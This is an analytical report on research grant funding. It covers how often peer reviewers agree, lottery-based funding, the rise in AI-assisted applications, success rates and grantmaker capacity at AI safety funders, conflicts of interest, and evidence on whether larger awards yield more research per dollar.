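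Reviewers seem to find weak applications easier to agree on. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Part of this gap is statistical, because if top scores are uncommon, two reviewers will rarely both give one by chance.

*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, draws on 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and covers the full range of applications. The reliability of a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29. Averaging the three to five reviews that an application usually received raised it to between 0.50 and 0.65. Reaching 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, would take 8 to 14 reviewers per application. Subject experts disagreed slightly more than general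 panel members. Reviewers disagreed just as much about applications for larger sums, so a funder that makes a few large awards cannot assume that its reviewers will agree more about them.

*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, however, found high agreement among the experts who assessed applications to an EU research training and mobility programme. Each proposal usually had three experts.

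When reliability is 0.5, two panels agree on a smaller share of the applications they fund as the success rate falls. Suppose two panels with that reliability independently score the same 100 applications, and the scores follow a bell curve. If each panel funds its top 30, they will agree on about 16. If each funds its top 10, they will agree on about three. Few applications score far above such a high cut-off, so a small difference in score can move one across it. Herbert and colleagues asked applicants how much overlap they would want between two panels that each funded 20 of 100 proposals. The most common answer was 15, but a reliability of 0.5 would give about nine.

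If the applications just above and below the funding cutoff are equally good, science loses nothing when reviewers choose one over the other. The rejection is still hard on the researcher, and the effort spent separating the two was wasted. If one is much better but reviewers cannot tell and fund the other, the field also loses the better project.

### Whether scores predict results

Danielle Li and Leila Agha found in 2015 that review scores help predict a grant's later publications and citations. Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* reproduces their paper, which covers 137,215 R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. NIH gives each application a percentile score, where lower is better. Li and Agha compared grants that the same panel had reviewed in the same year, and adjusted for the applicants' publications, earlier grants, experience and institutions.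 A score about 10 points worse predicted 7% fewer publications and 15% fewer citations. The relationship was steepest among the best scores, where a selective funder most needs to tell applications apart.

*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. The scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. If a funder had used them to choose half of these grants, only 58% of its choices would have come from the more cited half. Grants with scores of 2 or better earned more citations than the rest, but 17% of those with a perfect score of zero earned none.

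The two findings are compatible. The average grant in Li and Agha's sample led to 291 citations, so a 15% difference is about 44 citations, while the standard deviation was 574. Choosing by score raises the average a little, which is worthwhile across thousands of grants, but it barely helps predict which of two good applications will turn out better. Fang and colleagues also suggest that the correlation may partly reflect a general rise in citations over the period, as NIH became more selective. Li and Agha largely address this by comparing grants within the same year.

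Neither analysis includes rejected applications, so neither measures what NIH missed by rejecting them. About 1% of the funded grants in Li and Agha's data had scores worse than 50, which means NIH staff had probably chosen them despite the reviewers' scores. In that small group, worse scores went with more citations, so the staff may have known something the panels did not.

### Partial lotteries

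If reviewers can recognise good applications but cannot rank them, a funder could draw lots among the good ones. Fang and Casadevall (2016) proposed this for medical research in *Research Funding*. They argue that reviewers' biases do the most harm when few applications succeed, and that a lottery would make grant holders more varied in seniority, race and gender.

In the contest model, a lottery among qualified applicants also saves applicants time. If 45% of applicants qualify for the draw and a third of those win, the funder still supports 15%. Qualifying brings only a one-in-three chance of a grant, so it is worth only a third as much effort. The net gain per award is 0.28, the same as when the funder supports 45% outright. However, the average funded project is worth 0.66, instead of 0.81 without the lottery. Splitting each award into three produces the same tradeoff in the model, but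 a lottery leaves the winners with full-sized grants.

According to Gross and Bergstrom, two New Zealand funders and Germany's Volkswagen Foundation were using partial lotteries for exploratory research by 2019, but nobody had compared their efficiency with that of ordinary competitions. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* later examined another German scheme, which drew lots before peer review, and found a higher share of women and a lower estimated economic cost. These associations come from a single programme and do not show whether the research was as good.

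The main obstacle to funding by lottery is probably political. Barnett (2016), in *Funding by Lottery*, supports the idea but thinks agency staff and politicians find it unpalatable. *Why can't we make research grant allocation systems more consistent?* raises the worry that applicants would develop their projects less thoroughly if chance decided the outcome. Gross and Bergstrom count this reduction in effort as a saving, but whether it is one depends on how much of the work on a proposal improves the research. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection* points out that large groups could also suffer more from gaps in funding. This objection is stronger for renewals, where losing a draw could mean dismissing a team, than for first grants.

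For funders who would not accept a lottery, Gross and Bergstrom suggest rewarding completed research or having staff look for promising projects. Coefficient Giving already finds most of its grants through staff searches. This spares applicants from competing for funding, but it can favour people who are already successful or well connected.

### AI-written applications

James Wilsdon and Geraint Rees of University College London analysed data from 12 funders in seven research systems. They found that applications rose by 57% between the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the end of 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*. Early figures for 2026 suggest faster growth. If the number of awards stays the same, a 57% rise in applications cuts a success rate of 20% to under 13%.

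The main reason to attribute the rise in applications to AI is the timing. In Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, Wilsdon says only that AI is likely to account for a significant part of the increase. Science|Business' *Surge in proposals coincides with rising use of generative AI tools* reports success rates as low as 2% in some calls under Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, but notes that other factors contributed. Applications can also rise because budgets have stopped growing, as happened at NIH.

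Making proposals easier to write may not save applicants any time. In the contest model, if a tool makes every proposal easier to write by the same proportion, applicants write stronger proposals and give up as much research as before. AI could do more harm by making poor ideas as easy to write up well as good ones, because the competition relies on the difference in difficulty to sort them. Proposals may also be growing more alike. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) describes a study of 5,700 confidential proposals and 131,000 awards at NIH and the National Science Foundation. The study linked the growing use of language models to more generic ideas that often repeated earlier projects.

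NIH announced in July 2025 that it would not fund applications that AI had substantially developed. Wilsdon and Rees call such bans impossible to enforce, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’*. *The AI Grant Writing Paradox* (Griffin, 2026), a post on the blog of a company that sells grant-writing software, reports that NIH also limits each investigator to six applications a year. That limit is easier to enforce, but it does not stop total applications from rising as more people each send one or two.

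Wilsdon and Rees would prefer funders to give less weight to the written proposal and more to the researchers and their previous work. This might work well in established fields, but many applicants in AI safety have no long record, so it could shut out the newcomers that small grants are meant to reach.

### Short application forms

In *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, applicants reported spending about 22% of their time on budgets, justifications of resources, data plans and letters of support. A short form can postpone most of this work until after the decision. Applicants spent another 30% writing the case for support, which a page limit can reduce, and 28% on background reading, preliminary analysis and research design, much of which serious applicants will do however short the form is. Shorter forms also save reviewers reading time. According to Herbert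 and colleagues, NHMRC proposals ran to between 80 and 120 pages, of which only nine contained the key scientific information. But shorter forms do not remove the disagreement between reviewers, and a form that leaves out something important could make it worse.

The Australian Centre for Health Services Innovation used short proposals in four funding rounds in 2012 and 2013. *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* reports that applicants estimated spending about seven days on each proposal, a fifth of the NHMRC average, and received a decision within eight weeks. The grants were also much smaller, averaging about AU$57,000, so the short format may not explain all of the time saved.

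The centre received 304 applications and funded 21, so applicants spent about 103 days for each award, less than the 173 days at the NHMRC. But they spent about 180 days for every AU$100,000 awarded, compared with 28 at the NHMRC, where the average award was more than ten times as large. To match the NHMRC's 28 days without changing its success rate, the centre would have needed an application that took about one day.

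## Success rates and small applicant pools in AI safety

A low success rate can mean that a funder has too little money for the good proposals it receives, or that few of the proposals are good. Larger awards shut out good applicants in the first case but may not in the second, because the funder would have had money left over.

### Limits from money and from proposals

Suppose A people apply and a share q of them have proposals good enough to fund. A funder with budget B and awards of size s can pay for B/s awards but will make at most qA. The success rate is therefore the smaller of q and B/(sA). The round is money-limited if B/(sA) is smaller and proposal-limited if q is smaller.

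The table shows a funder with $10 million and 60 applicants, a quarter of them fundable.

| Award size | Awards the money could cover | Awards made | Success rate | Money left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 100 | 15 | 25% | $8.5M |
| $300,000 | 33 | 15 | 25% | $5.5M |
| $667,000 | 15 | 15 | 25% | $0 |
| $1 million | 10 | 10 | 17% | $0 |
| $2 million | 5 | 5 | 8% | $0 |

Awards can grow to about $667,000, or B/(qA), before any fundable applicant goes unfunded. That alone does not justify awards of that size. If each award were $300,000, the funder would have $5.5 million left, which it could keep for its next round or spend in part on finding more applicants.

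Chance has a large effect on small rounds. If each of A applicants independently has a probability q of being fundable, the standard deviation of the fundable share is the square root of q(1 − q)/A. With 40 applicants and a true rate of 20%, that is about 6 percentage points, so a third of such rounds would fall outside 14% to 26%. A drop from 25% one year to 15% the next would be weak evidence that applicants had got worse. In a money-limited round, the budget fixes the number of awards, so chance affects how many good applicants the funder turns away instead.

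A funder also has to choose a range of award sizes before it knows how many good proposals will arrive. The funder in the table expects 15 fundable applicants but could easily get 12 or 18, and the award size that uses up the budget exactly would then be $833,000 or $556,000. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer, set a range wide enough to allow for this. It offered around $10 million, with most grants between $100,000 and $2 million. But Astralis assessed applications as they arrived, so it had to set the size of early grants without seeing the later proposals.

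### Application counts in AI safety

Few application counts are available. Manifund's bulletin gives 2025 grant counts for Coefficient Giving, SFF and Schmidt Sciences, but no application counts. The table below covers funding calls with an application count or a good estimate of one.

The Corrigibility Research Fund supports work on corrigibility, roughly an AI system's willingness to let people correct it. Its sole manager, Max Harms, announced the first awards in *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* (2026). The Alignment Project's figures come from the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, and the project's mean award is calculated as if the first round used the full £27 million. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, ran an early grant round with Elon Musk's money. In *AI grant results*, Tegmark (2015) gives the number of applicants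 and says that roughly the strongest quarter could submit full proposals, so at most about a quarter of applicants could have received awards.

The Long-Term Future Fund accepted applications year-round and received an average of 69 a month in 2022, according to Bergal (2023). Manifund estimates that the fund made 100 to 200 grants a year in that period, totaling $5 million to $6 million annually. The fund's row in the table is an estimate based on these figures.

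| Call | Applications | Awards | Success rate | Mean award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | about 300 | at most about 75 | at most 25% | no figure |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2022 | about 830 | 100–200 | 12–24% | $25,000–$60,000 |
| Alignment Project, first round | over 800 | 60 | under 7.5% | about £450,000 |
| grantmaking.ai, 2026 | 581 | 33 | 5.7% | $30,303 |
| Corrigibility Research Fund, 2026 | over 100 | 8 | under 8% | $16,500 |

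The three recent calls had similar success rates, even though the Alignment Project's awards were many times larger than those of the other two. Its budget was also larger, so award size may still affect success rates.

### Which rounds ran out of money

Reviewers in the grantmaking.ai round endorsed 91 proposals, or 16% of those submitted, and the $1 million covered 33 awards. If an endorsement meant that a proposal was good enough to fund, the round was limited by money, since funding all 91 at the same average would have cost about $2.8 million. Splitting the $1 million equally among all 91 would have given each about $11,000, which is above the $5,000 minimum the rules allowed, but many of the projects may not have been workable on a little over a third of the average award.

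The Corrigibility Research Fund was also short of money. Harms (2026), in *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications*, rated about 10% of the applications very promising and another 15% promising. The mean request was about $30,000, so funding just the very promising applications would have cost roughly $300,000, twice the most he could spend. Harms writes that many more applicants deserved funding and names nine he strongly considered. He spread the money partly by favouring small requests, including one from a physician who received $1,500 for a pilot study.

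Harms' estimates of q are one person's judgment, but he checked them using Anthropic's AI model Claude. He gave it 93 applications and a draft of his criteria, then reconsidered the cases where its assessment differed from his. As a result, he moved about 9% of all applicants out of the promising group and about 4% into it. This lowered the promising share from 25% to about 20%, which was still far more than he could fund.

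The case of the Alignment Project is less certain. The AI Security Institute shortlisted 101 of the 800 or more proposals and funded 60 of them. It does not say whether the other 41 fell short on quality or the money ran out. The project's budget grew from £15 million at its launch to £27 million when it announced the awards. At the mean award, £15 million would have paid for only 33 projects. OpenAI, which provided part of the increase, said its contribution raised the number of vetted projects the programme could support, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. This suggests that good proposals lacked funding, at least before the new donors joined.

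The Future of Life Institute's applicants asked for about $100 million in total. Funding the strongest quarter would have cost about $25 million if their requests were average in size. Tegmark expected very difficult choices among them, which also suggests a shortage of money, but he wrote this before the institute had seen the full proposals.

The Long-Term Future Fund seems to have become less short of good applicants between 2019 and late 2020. *Long-Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) reports that the fund received an unexpected donation of about $715,000 after applications had closed. Its managers reopened applications for two weeks, evidently because they thought more applicants would help them spend the extra money well. EA Funds' *November 2020* (2020) reports that applications had tripled from one round to the next, while the number of high-quality ones had doubled.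 The share of applications that were high-quality therefore fell by about a third, even though the fund had twice as many good proposals to choose from.

The fund raised its bar for grants at the end of 2022 because less funding was available. Bergal estimates that the new bar would have excluded 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier that year. Applications then rose to 90 a month in early 2023. The fund also put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants above its bar, according to EA Funds' *April 2023* (2023).

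A funder's bar depends partly on its budget, so q depends on the funder as well as the applicants. A funder with plenty of money can call a round proposal-limited when the actual limit is the high bar it has chosen to keep. Coefficient Giving, for instance, expects to keep refusing some good proposals so it can concentrate on its most important bets.

Budgets can change too. SFF estimated that its 2026 main round would distribute $14 million to $28 million, but it recommended $63 million across 115 grants. Dustin Moskovitz had joined as a second donor, but Jaan Tallinn's share alone was $34 million, more than the top of the estimate. Lightcone Commons expected a first round of $15 million to $25 million and now expects about $45 million. A fixed budget for small grants can run out quickly, but donors of this size can spend more if evaluators bring them enough projects they like. Their spending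 is more likely to be limited by a shortage of good proposals, or of people to assess them, than by a shortage of money.

### Grantmaker capacity

A third limit is grantmaker capacity, the number of proposals that a funder's staff can find, assess and follow. Coefficient Giving reports that a shortage of staff time is the main limit on its impact.

In the example with 60 applicants, suppose the staff have time to assess only 20 proposals, chosen roughly at random. They will find about five fundable proposals, which at $667,000 each use only $3.3 million of the $10 million budget. To spend the whole budget, the funder would have to raise the average award to $2 million. More generally, a funder that can assess K proposals needs an average award of B/(qK) to spend its budget. If the staff can pick out the better applications in a quick first screening, they will find more than five and can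 make the awards smaller.

One $10 million grant also takes less staff time than 100 grants of $100,000. If each small grant takes 10 hours to assess, all 100 take 1,000 hours, or about six months of one person's work. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. One person working eight hours a day for those 12 days would have spent 96 hours, less than one hour per $100,000. The approval was probably faster than is typical for a grant of that size, since Coefficient Giving presents it as an example of its speed and Tsimerman holds a Fields Medal.

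Manifund estimates that Coefficient Giving has the equivalent of about 75 full-time staff working on AI safety. If their grants averaged $42,000, Manifund's mean per project, they would have to make about 24,000 grants, or 320 each, to give away the $1 billion expected for 2026. If their grants averaged $3.3 million, the mean of Coefficient Giving's listed grants for 2026, they would need to make only about 300, or four each.

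Existing grantees are especially attractive to a funder in this position because its staff already know them. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers encouraged the research organisations Redwood Research and Epoch AI to propose bigger plans, then recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood and $68 million over three years for Epoch. Capacity was one reason the awards were so large. Another was that Coefficient Giving thinks very powerful AI may arrive soon and wants organisations to grow before then.

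Coefficient Giving has also shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. This lets the same staff make more grants, but combining lighter checks with larger awards raises the cost of each mistake. A funder could reasonably accept this for an organisation it has watched for years, but the case is weaker for a new one such as Resolution, which received $160 million to scale up alignment research under Geoffrey Irving.

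Light checks are easier to defend for very small grants, because a bad grant wastes little money. BlueDot Impact's rapid grants take 15 minutes to apply for, and decisions take five days on average. BlueDot made 104 of these grants in 17 days of October 2026, about six a day. Big funders may find such small grants impractical because they apply a similar procedure to grants of every size.

A large funder can also have another organisation make its small grants, so that it assesses one large grant instead of many small ones. Coefficient Giving did this in September 2026, when it moved its career-transition programme to BlueDot with a grant to support it. But the second organisation needs the capacity to evaluate applicants. FAR.AI received $12 million from Open Philanthropy for a grant programme, according to its page *Grantmaking*, but has considered only researchers nominated by experts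 with a strong record, because it could not evaluate more. The page lists four grants, all to researchers at universities. FAR.AI plans to hold public calls as well.

Staff shortages can affect a fund before it turns anyone away. EA Funds' *December 2021* (2021) says the Long-Term Future Fund's managers shortened their public explanations of grants in 2021 because they had more grants and limited time. Shortages can also affect which applications succeed. The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose grants cover many fields besides AI safety, funded 42 of 654 applications (6.4%) in 2025. Its *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) says some good ideas failed because reviewers could not examine them deeply enough to feel comfortable, and others because of conflicts of interest or a lack of money. A lack of money can therefore rule out some applicants in a round while limited review capacity rules out others.

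### Conflicts of interest in a small field

In a small field, the people who know enough to judge a proposal often know the applicant or compete with them. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* lists among the round's reviewers Ryan Kidd, who runs the research training programme MATS, and Gavin Leech, who co-founded the consultancy Arb Research. Both also give money through Manifund's regranting programme, where they supported Apart Research, another organisation that trains AI safety researchers. An applicant whom either reviewer dislikes could therefore lose two chances of funding.

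The Alignment Project has a more direct overlap. Yoshua Bengio sits on its advisory board, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*, and LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, received one of the 60 awards. The AI Security Institute describes an assessment by expert reviewers and a moderation board but does not say whether anyone recused themselves. Bengio may have had no part in the decision. OpenAI and Anthropic also support the project, which could fund research critical of their methods, though OpenAI says its money does not influence which proposals win.

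SFF created a panel of outside organisations in 2026 to comment on disputed grants, after a round in which some applications recommended by evaluators did not go ahead. One of the panel's nine members, FAR.AI, had received funding from SFF. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs SFF's rounds, says the panel's opinions are not binding, although it wrongly said in earlier messages that the panel could approve or veto grants.

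Harms had worked with some of his applicants before they applied. His largest award, $35,000, went to Ian Kahn, who had become one of the main people Harms talked to about his own approach to corrigibility. At least two other awards support work on that approach. Harms argues that he often learns more from a person's record than from their application, but admits that relying on records gives well-known people more than their share and makes the field insular. Several of his grantees, however, were new to AI safety.

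Strict conflict-of-interest rules can leave applications with fewer reviewers, and those excluded will often be the ones who know the subject best. If each of three reviewers has to step aside from a fifth of the applications, independently of the others, only about half of the applications will keep all three. A funder can bring in experts from neighbouring fields, but they may need more time to understand the proposals. It can also let reviewers with conflicts take part and publish their interests. Manifund's regrantors do some of this by explaining their grants in public, and at least one comment includes a conflict-of-interest note. Disclosure keeps the reviewer's knowledge, but someone else has to notice when a conflict has biased a decision.

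### Invitation-only funding

When a funder considers only people it has invited, most of the selection happens before anyone applies. FAR.AI could fund every researcher it considered and still be very selective, because its nominators would already have passed over everyone else. Macroscopic finds most of its grants through its own research and does not answer most of the proposals it receives. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has no open application. An outsider could learn little about their own chances from a high success rate at such a funder.

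Screening creates the same problem in open calls. The Alignment Project funded at most 7.5% of all applicants but 59% of those it shortlisted. In SFF's past rounds, over 95% of the applications that evaluators considered had already received a Speculation Grant, so a success rate for the main round alone would leave out applicants rejected at that earlier stage.

Invitation-only funding can be a sensible use of scarce staff time, and it lets a funder approach people who would never have applied. But without applications from outside its network, the funder cannot directly estimate how many good proposals it has missed, and it may believe that good projects are scarce when it has not seen them.

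Success rates for separate calls can also make the field look harder to enter than it is. Lightcone Commons imports applications from grantmaking.ai, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund, and Harms advised many of the people he rejected to apply there. One proposal can count as a failure in three calls before it succeeds in a fourth. Someone who applied to four calls that each funded 6% of applicants would have a 22% chance of at least one award if the decisions were independent. The real chance is probably lower for most people, because the calls share some reviewers and a weak proposal is likely to fail everywhere. Measuring how many good projects go unfunded would require following each proposal across all the funders that considered it.

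## Whether larger awards produce more research

Larger awards save funders staff time, but they buy more research per dollar only if a recipient's output grows faster than its funding. Most studies of public science funders find that output grows more slowly than funding. But few of these studies separate the effect of the money from differences between recipients.

### Output curves

Some projects need a minimum amount of money to work. Beyond that, each extra dollar tends to add less, because the leader has less time for each team member and has already funded the best ideas. The invented numbers below follow this pattern for a funder with $1.2 million a year.

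| Annual cost of each award | Papers per award | Papers added per extra $100,000 | Average papers per $100,000 | Awards | Total papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 12 | 12 |
| $200,000 | 4 | 3 | 2.0 | 6 | 24 |
| $300,000 | 6 | 2 | 2.0 | 4 | 24 |
| $400,000 | 7 | 1 | 1.75 | 3 | 21 |
| $600,000 | 8 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 2 | 16 |

The funder gets the most papers per dollar from awards of $200,000 or $300,000. A recipient's average output is a poor guide to what more funding would add. For example, a recipient with $400,000 produces an average of 1.75 papers per $100,000, but another $100,000 would add only half a paper.

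Several studies fit a formula in which output is proportional to *F*^*b*, where *F* is funding. Doubling one recipient's funding multiplies their output by 2^*b*. Splitting a fixed budget into twice as many awards of half the size multiplies total output by 2^(1 − *b*). The split raises the total by 41% if *b* is 0.5, leaves it unchanged if *b* is 1, and lowers it if *b* is above 1. The calculation for the split assumes that the additional recipients are as productive as the original ones. The formula cannot describe returns that rise and then fall, because *b* is the same at every funding level.

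### Evidence from public funders

The broadest summary is *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019), which screened 3,567 articles and examined 92. Nineteen of these compared grant size with recipients' scientific performance. In 17, larger grants had no visible effect, were associated with worse performance, or brought level or diminishing returns above a certain size. The other two found positive effects but did not check whether returns fell at larger sizes.

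This count makes the findings look more uniform than they are. The grant size at which returns fell varied widely between studies, and diminishing returns above $1 million are not an argument against a $500,000 grant. More than half of the 92 papers concern the United States or Canada, and nearly half cover medicine.

*Big Science vs. Little Science* (Fortin and Currie, 2013) studied 374 university researchers in animal biology, chemistry and ecology who won grants from Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council in 2002. The exponent *b* relating the number of papers to funding was about 0.4 in animal biology and ecology and 0.84 in chemistry. For total citations, *b* ranged from 0.73 to 1.14, and the data were consistent with constant returns (*b* = 1) in all three fields. Funding explained at most 28% of the variation between researchers on any measure.

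The case for small grants was stronger for highly cited papers, where *b* was between 0.22 and 0.43. Fortin and Currie also compared one researcher on twice the average grant with two on average grants. The better-funded researcher's best paper would be expected to receive 58% more citations than the best paper from one researcher on an average grant, but 14% fewer than the best paper from the pair. The pair also produced 20% more highly cited papers than the better-funded researcher.

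The results of a larger Canadian study are less consistent than its title suggests. *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues, 2016) covered 12,720 researchers in Quebec, with grants from 1998 to 2012 and papers from 2000 to 2013. In the full data, *b* was between 0.08 and 0.32 for every field and measure. Without outliers it was much higher: for the number of papers, it was 0.40 in health, 0.64 in social science and 0.92 in natural science and engineering. For highly cited papers in natural science and engineering it was 1.22, which means increasing returns.

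Mongeon and colleagues also treat a *b* below 1 for average citations per paper as diminishing returns, which is a severe test because the average would have to double whenever funding doubled. Total citations are the number of papers times the average per paper, so *b* for the total is roughly the sum of the two values. Without outliers, the sum is about 0.7 in health, 1.4 in social science and 1.8 in natural science and engineering. With outliers, it is between 0.4 and 0.6. Whether total citations show diminishing returns in social science and in natural science and engineering therefore depends on a few unusual researchers.

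Many of those outliers were the best-funded people in the province. The top 20 in health received 27 times as much money as their colleagues but published only about six times as many papers. This may be weaker evidence against very large awards than it appears. Many of the top 20 in natural science and engineering were deans or heads of department, and Mongeon and colleagues suggest that such people may lend their reputation to an application while others do the research. If so, the study attributes money to people who did not spend it, because it divides each grant equally among the named applicants.

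Bloch, Schneider and Sinkjær (2016), in *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants*, studied much larger awards, held by 57 Danish centres of excellence. Most of the centres had funding for up to ten years. Average citations per paper, adjusted for field and year, rose with the annual grant until about €1.45 million and then fell. Grant size had no detectable effect on the share of a centre's papers that were among the 10% most cited in their field.

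Average citations peak at annual grants of €1.45 million, but awards of that size do not necessarily give the best value. The study's coefficients imply that an 81% increase in a centre's annual grant, from €0.8 million to €1.45 million, would raise average citations by about 22% of the typical level. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many more papers the centre would publish and what a second centre could do with the extra money. Bloch and colleagues say their findings contradict Fortin and Currie's, but Fortin and Currie measured the total output of individuals with far smaller grants.

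Aagaard and colleagues summarise several analyses by NIH staff. In 2010 Berg analysed 2,938 grants from the institute he then ran. He found that output rose only modestly once a laboratory had more than about $250,000 to $300,000 a year, and fell above about $750,000. Among 1,755 grants from the mental health institute, however, returns for basic research diminished only above about $4.5 million per grant.

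Another comparison found no advantage for larger or smaller grants. NIH's heart institute funded 458 grants in 2009 from its ordinary budget, with a median of $1.87 million, and 165 from economic stimulus money, with a median of $1.03 million. After adjustment for other differences, both groups had about the same citation impact per $1 million, which is close to constant returns to grant size.

*Marginal Returns and Levels of Research Grant Support among Scientists*, by Lauer, Roychowdhury and colleagues, was the NIH analysis with the most influence on policy. It covered 71,936 researchers whom NIH funded between 1996 and 2014 and found diminishing returns in citation impact as grant support increased. In 2017 NIH used this work to justify the Grant Support Index, a points system that would have limited most investigators to the equivalent of three standard research grants. NIH dropped the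 plan the same year.

Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023), in *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*, measured new topics instead of citations. They examined 182,810 Japanese grants in life science and medicine that began between 1991 and 2013, and counted the fast-growing index terms attached to papers by each grant's lead investigator. Investigators with larger grants used more of these terms, but the number per yen was highest for grants totaling less than 5 million yen (roughly $45,000 at 110 yen to the dollar). For terms that later became widespread, even the average per investigator fell once grants exceeded 50 million yen.

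### Whether returns rise before they fall

The studies disagree about the effect of small amounts of funding. Fortin and Currie saw signs that funding made no difference below about 16,000 to 25,000 Canadian dollars a year, but their sample was too small to confirm it. In Quebec, there was no sign of a minimum below which funding had no effect. Output generally rose fastest at the lowest amounts and began to flatten at around 50,000 Canadian dollars a year. In natural science and engineering, output kept rising past that point, but more slowly, and declined above about 300,000 dollars. Mongeon and colleagues also cite German research in which efficiency first rose with outside funding and then fell.

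Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers draw their graphs. NIH plotted funding against impact on logarithmic scales, where a curve can flatten while impact is still growing faster than funding. If the slope *b* falls from 2 to 1.5, doubling the funding still more than doubles the output. In *The Rule of 21, Part 2*, a 2017 Calling Bullshit case study, the biologist Carl Bergstrom criticises NIH for confusing a flattening curve on such a plot with diminishing returns.

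Aagaard and colleagues conclude that grants can be too small or too large. That seems the safest reading of the evidence, since none of these studies finds a minimum grant size that holds across fields.

### Differences between recipients

Bergstrom's more basic objection is that NIH's analysis compares different people at different levels of funding, whereas a funder wants to know what would happen if it changed one person's funding. If reviewers have any skill, the people with the most money will also tend to be the most productive per dollar.

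Suppose three researchers each have constant returns. The weakest has $100,000 and produces one paper, the middle one has $200,000 and produces four, and the strongest has $400,000 and produces nine. Moving $100,000 from the strongest to the weakest would gain one paper and lose 2.25. But a curve through the three points appears to show diminishing returns, because it rises by three papers per $100,000 at first and then by 2.5. Judged by that curve, the same move would gain three papers and lose 2.5.

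Reviewers seem to give better-rated projects more money. *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment* (2015), an NIH study of 6,873 heart research grants, found that grants with better review scores had larger budgets, but it found no link between the scores and the number of highly cited papers per $1 million. If better-rated applicants had an advantage in productivity per dollar, their larger budgets apparently offset it.

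Fortin and Currie control for lasting differences in ability by comparing researchers with their own earlier records. Researchers whose grants grew between 2002–2005 and 2006–2009 did not, on average, publish more as a result. The comparison could still miss an effect if the extra money produced papers only after the study ended.

Other studies use comparison groups. According to Aagaard and colleagues, a South African study matched holders of well-funded research chairs with similar researchers who had none. Each additional paper from a chair holder cost 22 times as much as one from an equivalent researcher. Bloch and colleagues describe a Japanese study that compared members of centres of excellence with a control group, before and after the funding. Publications rose significantly in four of eight fields. Citations rose in three fields and fell in mathematics and physics. The best available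 comparisons do not settle whether larger or smaller grants produce more research, though the South African result gives strong reason for caution about very generous support for established researchers.

*The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2007) compares NIH applicants from 1980 to 2000 who fell just above and just below the funding cutoff, and who should have been similar in ability. This is a good way to measure what a grant adds, but it does not show whether one large grant produces more research than two small ones, because it compares a grant with no grant.

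The remaining large studies do less to account for selection. Bloch and colleagues adjust for each centre's past performance but have no comparison group. Mongeon and colleagues do not adjust for career stage or team size and say that their results do not establish cause. Ohniwa and colleagues report output before and after each grant, but their measure of value for money divides all of an investigator's publications in the six years after the grant by its size.

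That method favours small grants because professors publish some papers without any grant. Suppose every professor produces four papers from salaried time, plus one for each $50,000 in grants. One professor with $100,000 produces six papers, and two with $50,000 each produce 10 between them. Splitting the money appears to add four papers only because the first total omits the four that the second professor would have written without a grant. The Japanese study also leaves out papers by other team members, which makes large grants look worse.

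In AI safety, a small award could make a larger difference to an independent researcher than to a professor, because a researcher without a university salary may produce almost nothing without a grant.

### Breakthroughs and minimum scale

Most of these studies count papers and citations, which are a poor measure of rare breakthroughs. Ohniwa and colleagues point out that papers on new topics often appear in less prominent journals and attract citations late, but Bloch and colleagues counted at most four years of citations. Aagaard and colleagues think this bias makes small grants look worse than they are. That would be true if holders of small grants do more original work, which citation studies cannot establish.

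Fortin and Currie reply that each grant is a separate attempt at a discovery, so funding more people raises the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose a $1 million award has a 5% chance of leading to a breakthrough. Two independent awards have a 9.75% chance of producing at least one. A single $2 million award is better only if it raises the chance above 9.75%. It might do so if the second million pays for a decisive experiment, but would probably not if it pays for more work of the same kind. (Funding more groups also affects the variety of approaches, which matters for reasons other than the number of attempts.)

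Some research is impossible below a certain cost. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* gives telescopes, particle accelerators and supercomputers as examples, and adds that small groups may lack the interactions that lead to major advances. These are good reasons to fund some large projects, but they do not justify large awards for projects without such needs. Many researchers can also share one facility while each holding a small grant.

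Based on earlier research, Bloch and colleagues put the minimum size of an effective group at around five to eight members. They found no conclusive evidence that larger groups are more productive per person.

Concentrating money on the best people could also make sense even if research has no minimum scale, because a few scientists produce a large share of important work and past performance predicts later performance. In Fortin and Currie's data, researchers' earlier impact was the best predictor of their later impact, regardless of changes in funding. This supports choosing recipients by their record, but it does not show that they need more money, since they stayed productive whether or not their grants grew.

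### NIH's proposed limit on grants per investigator

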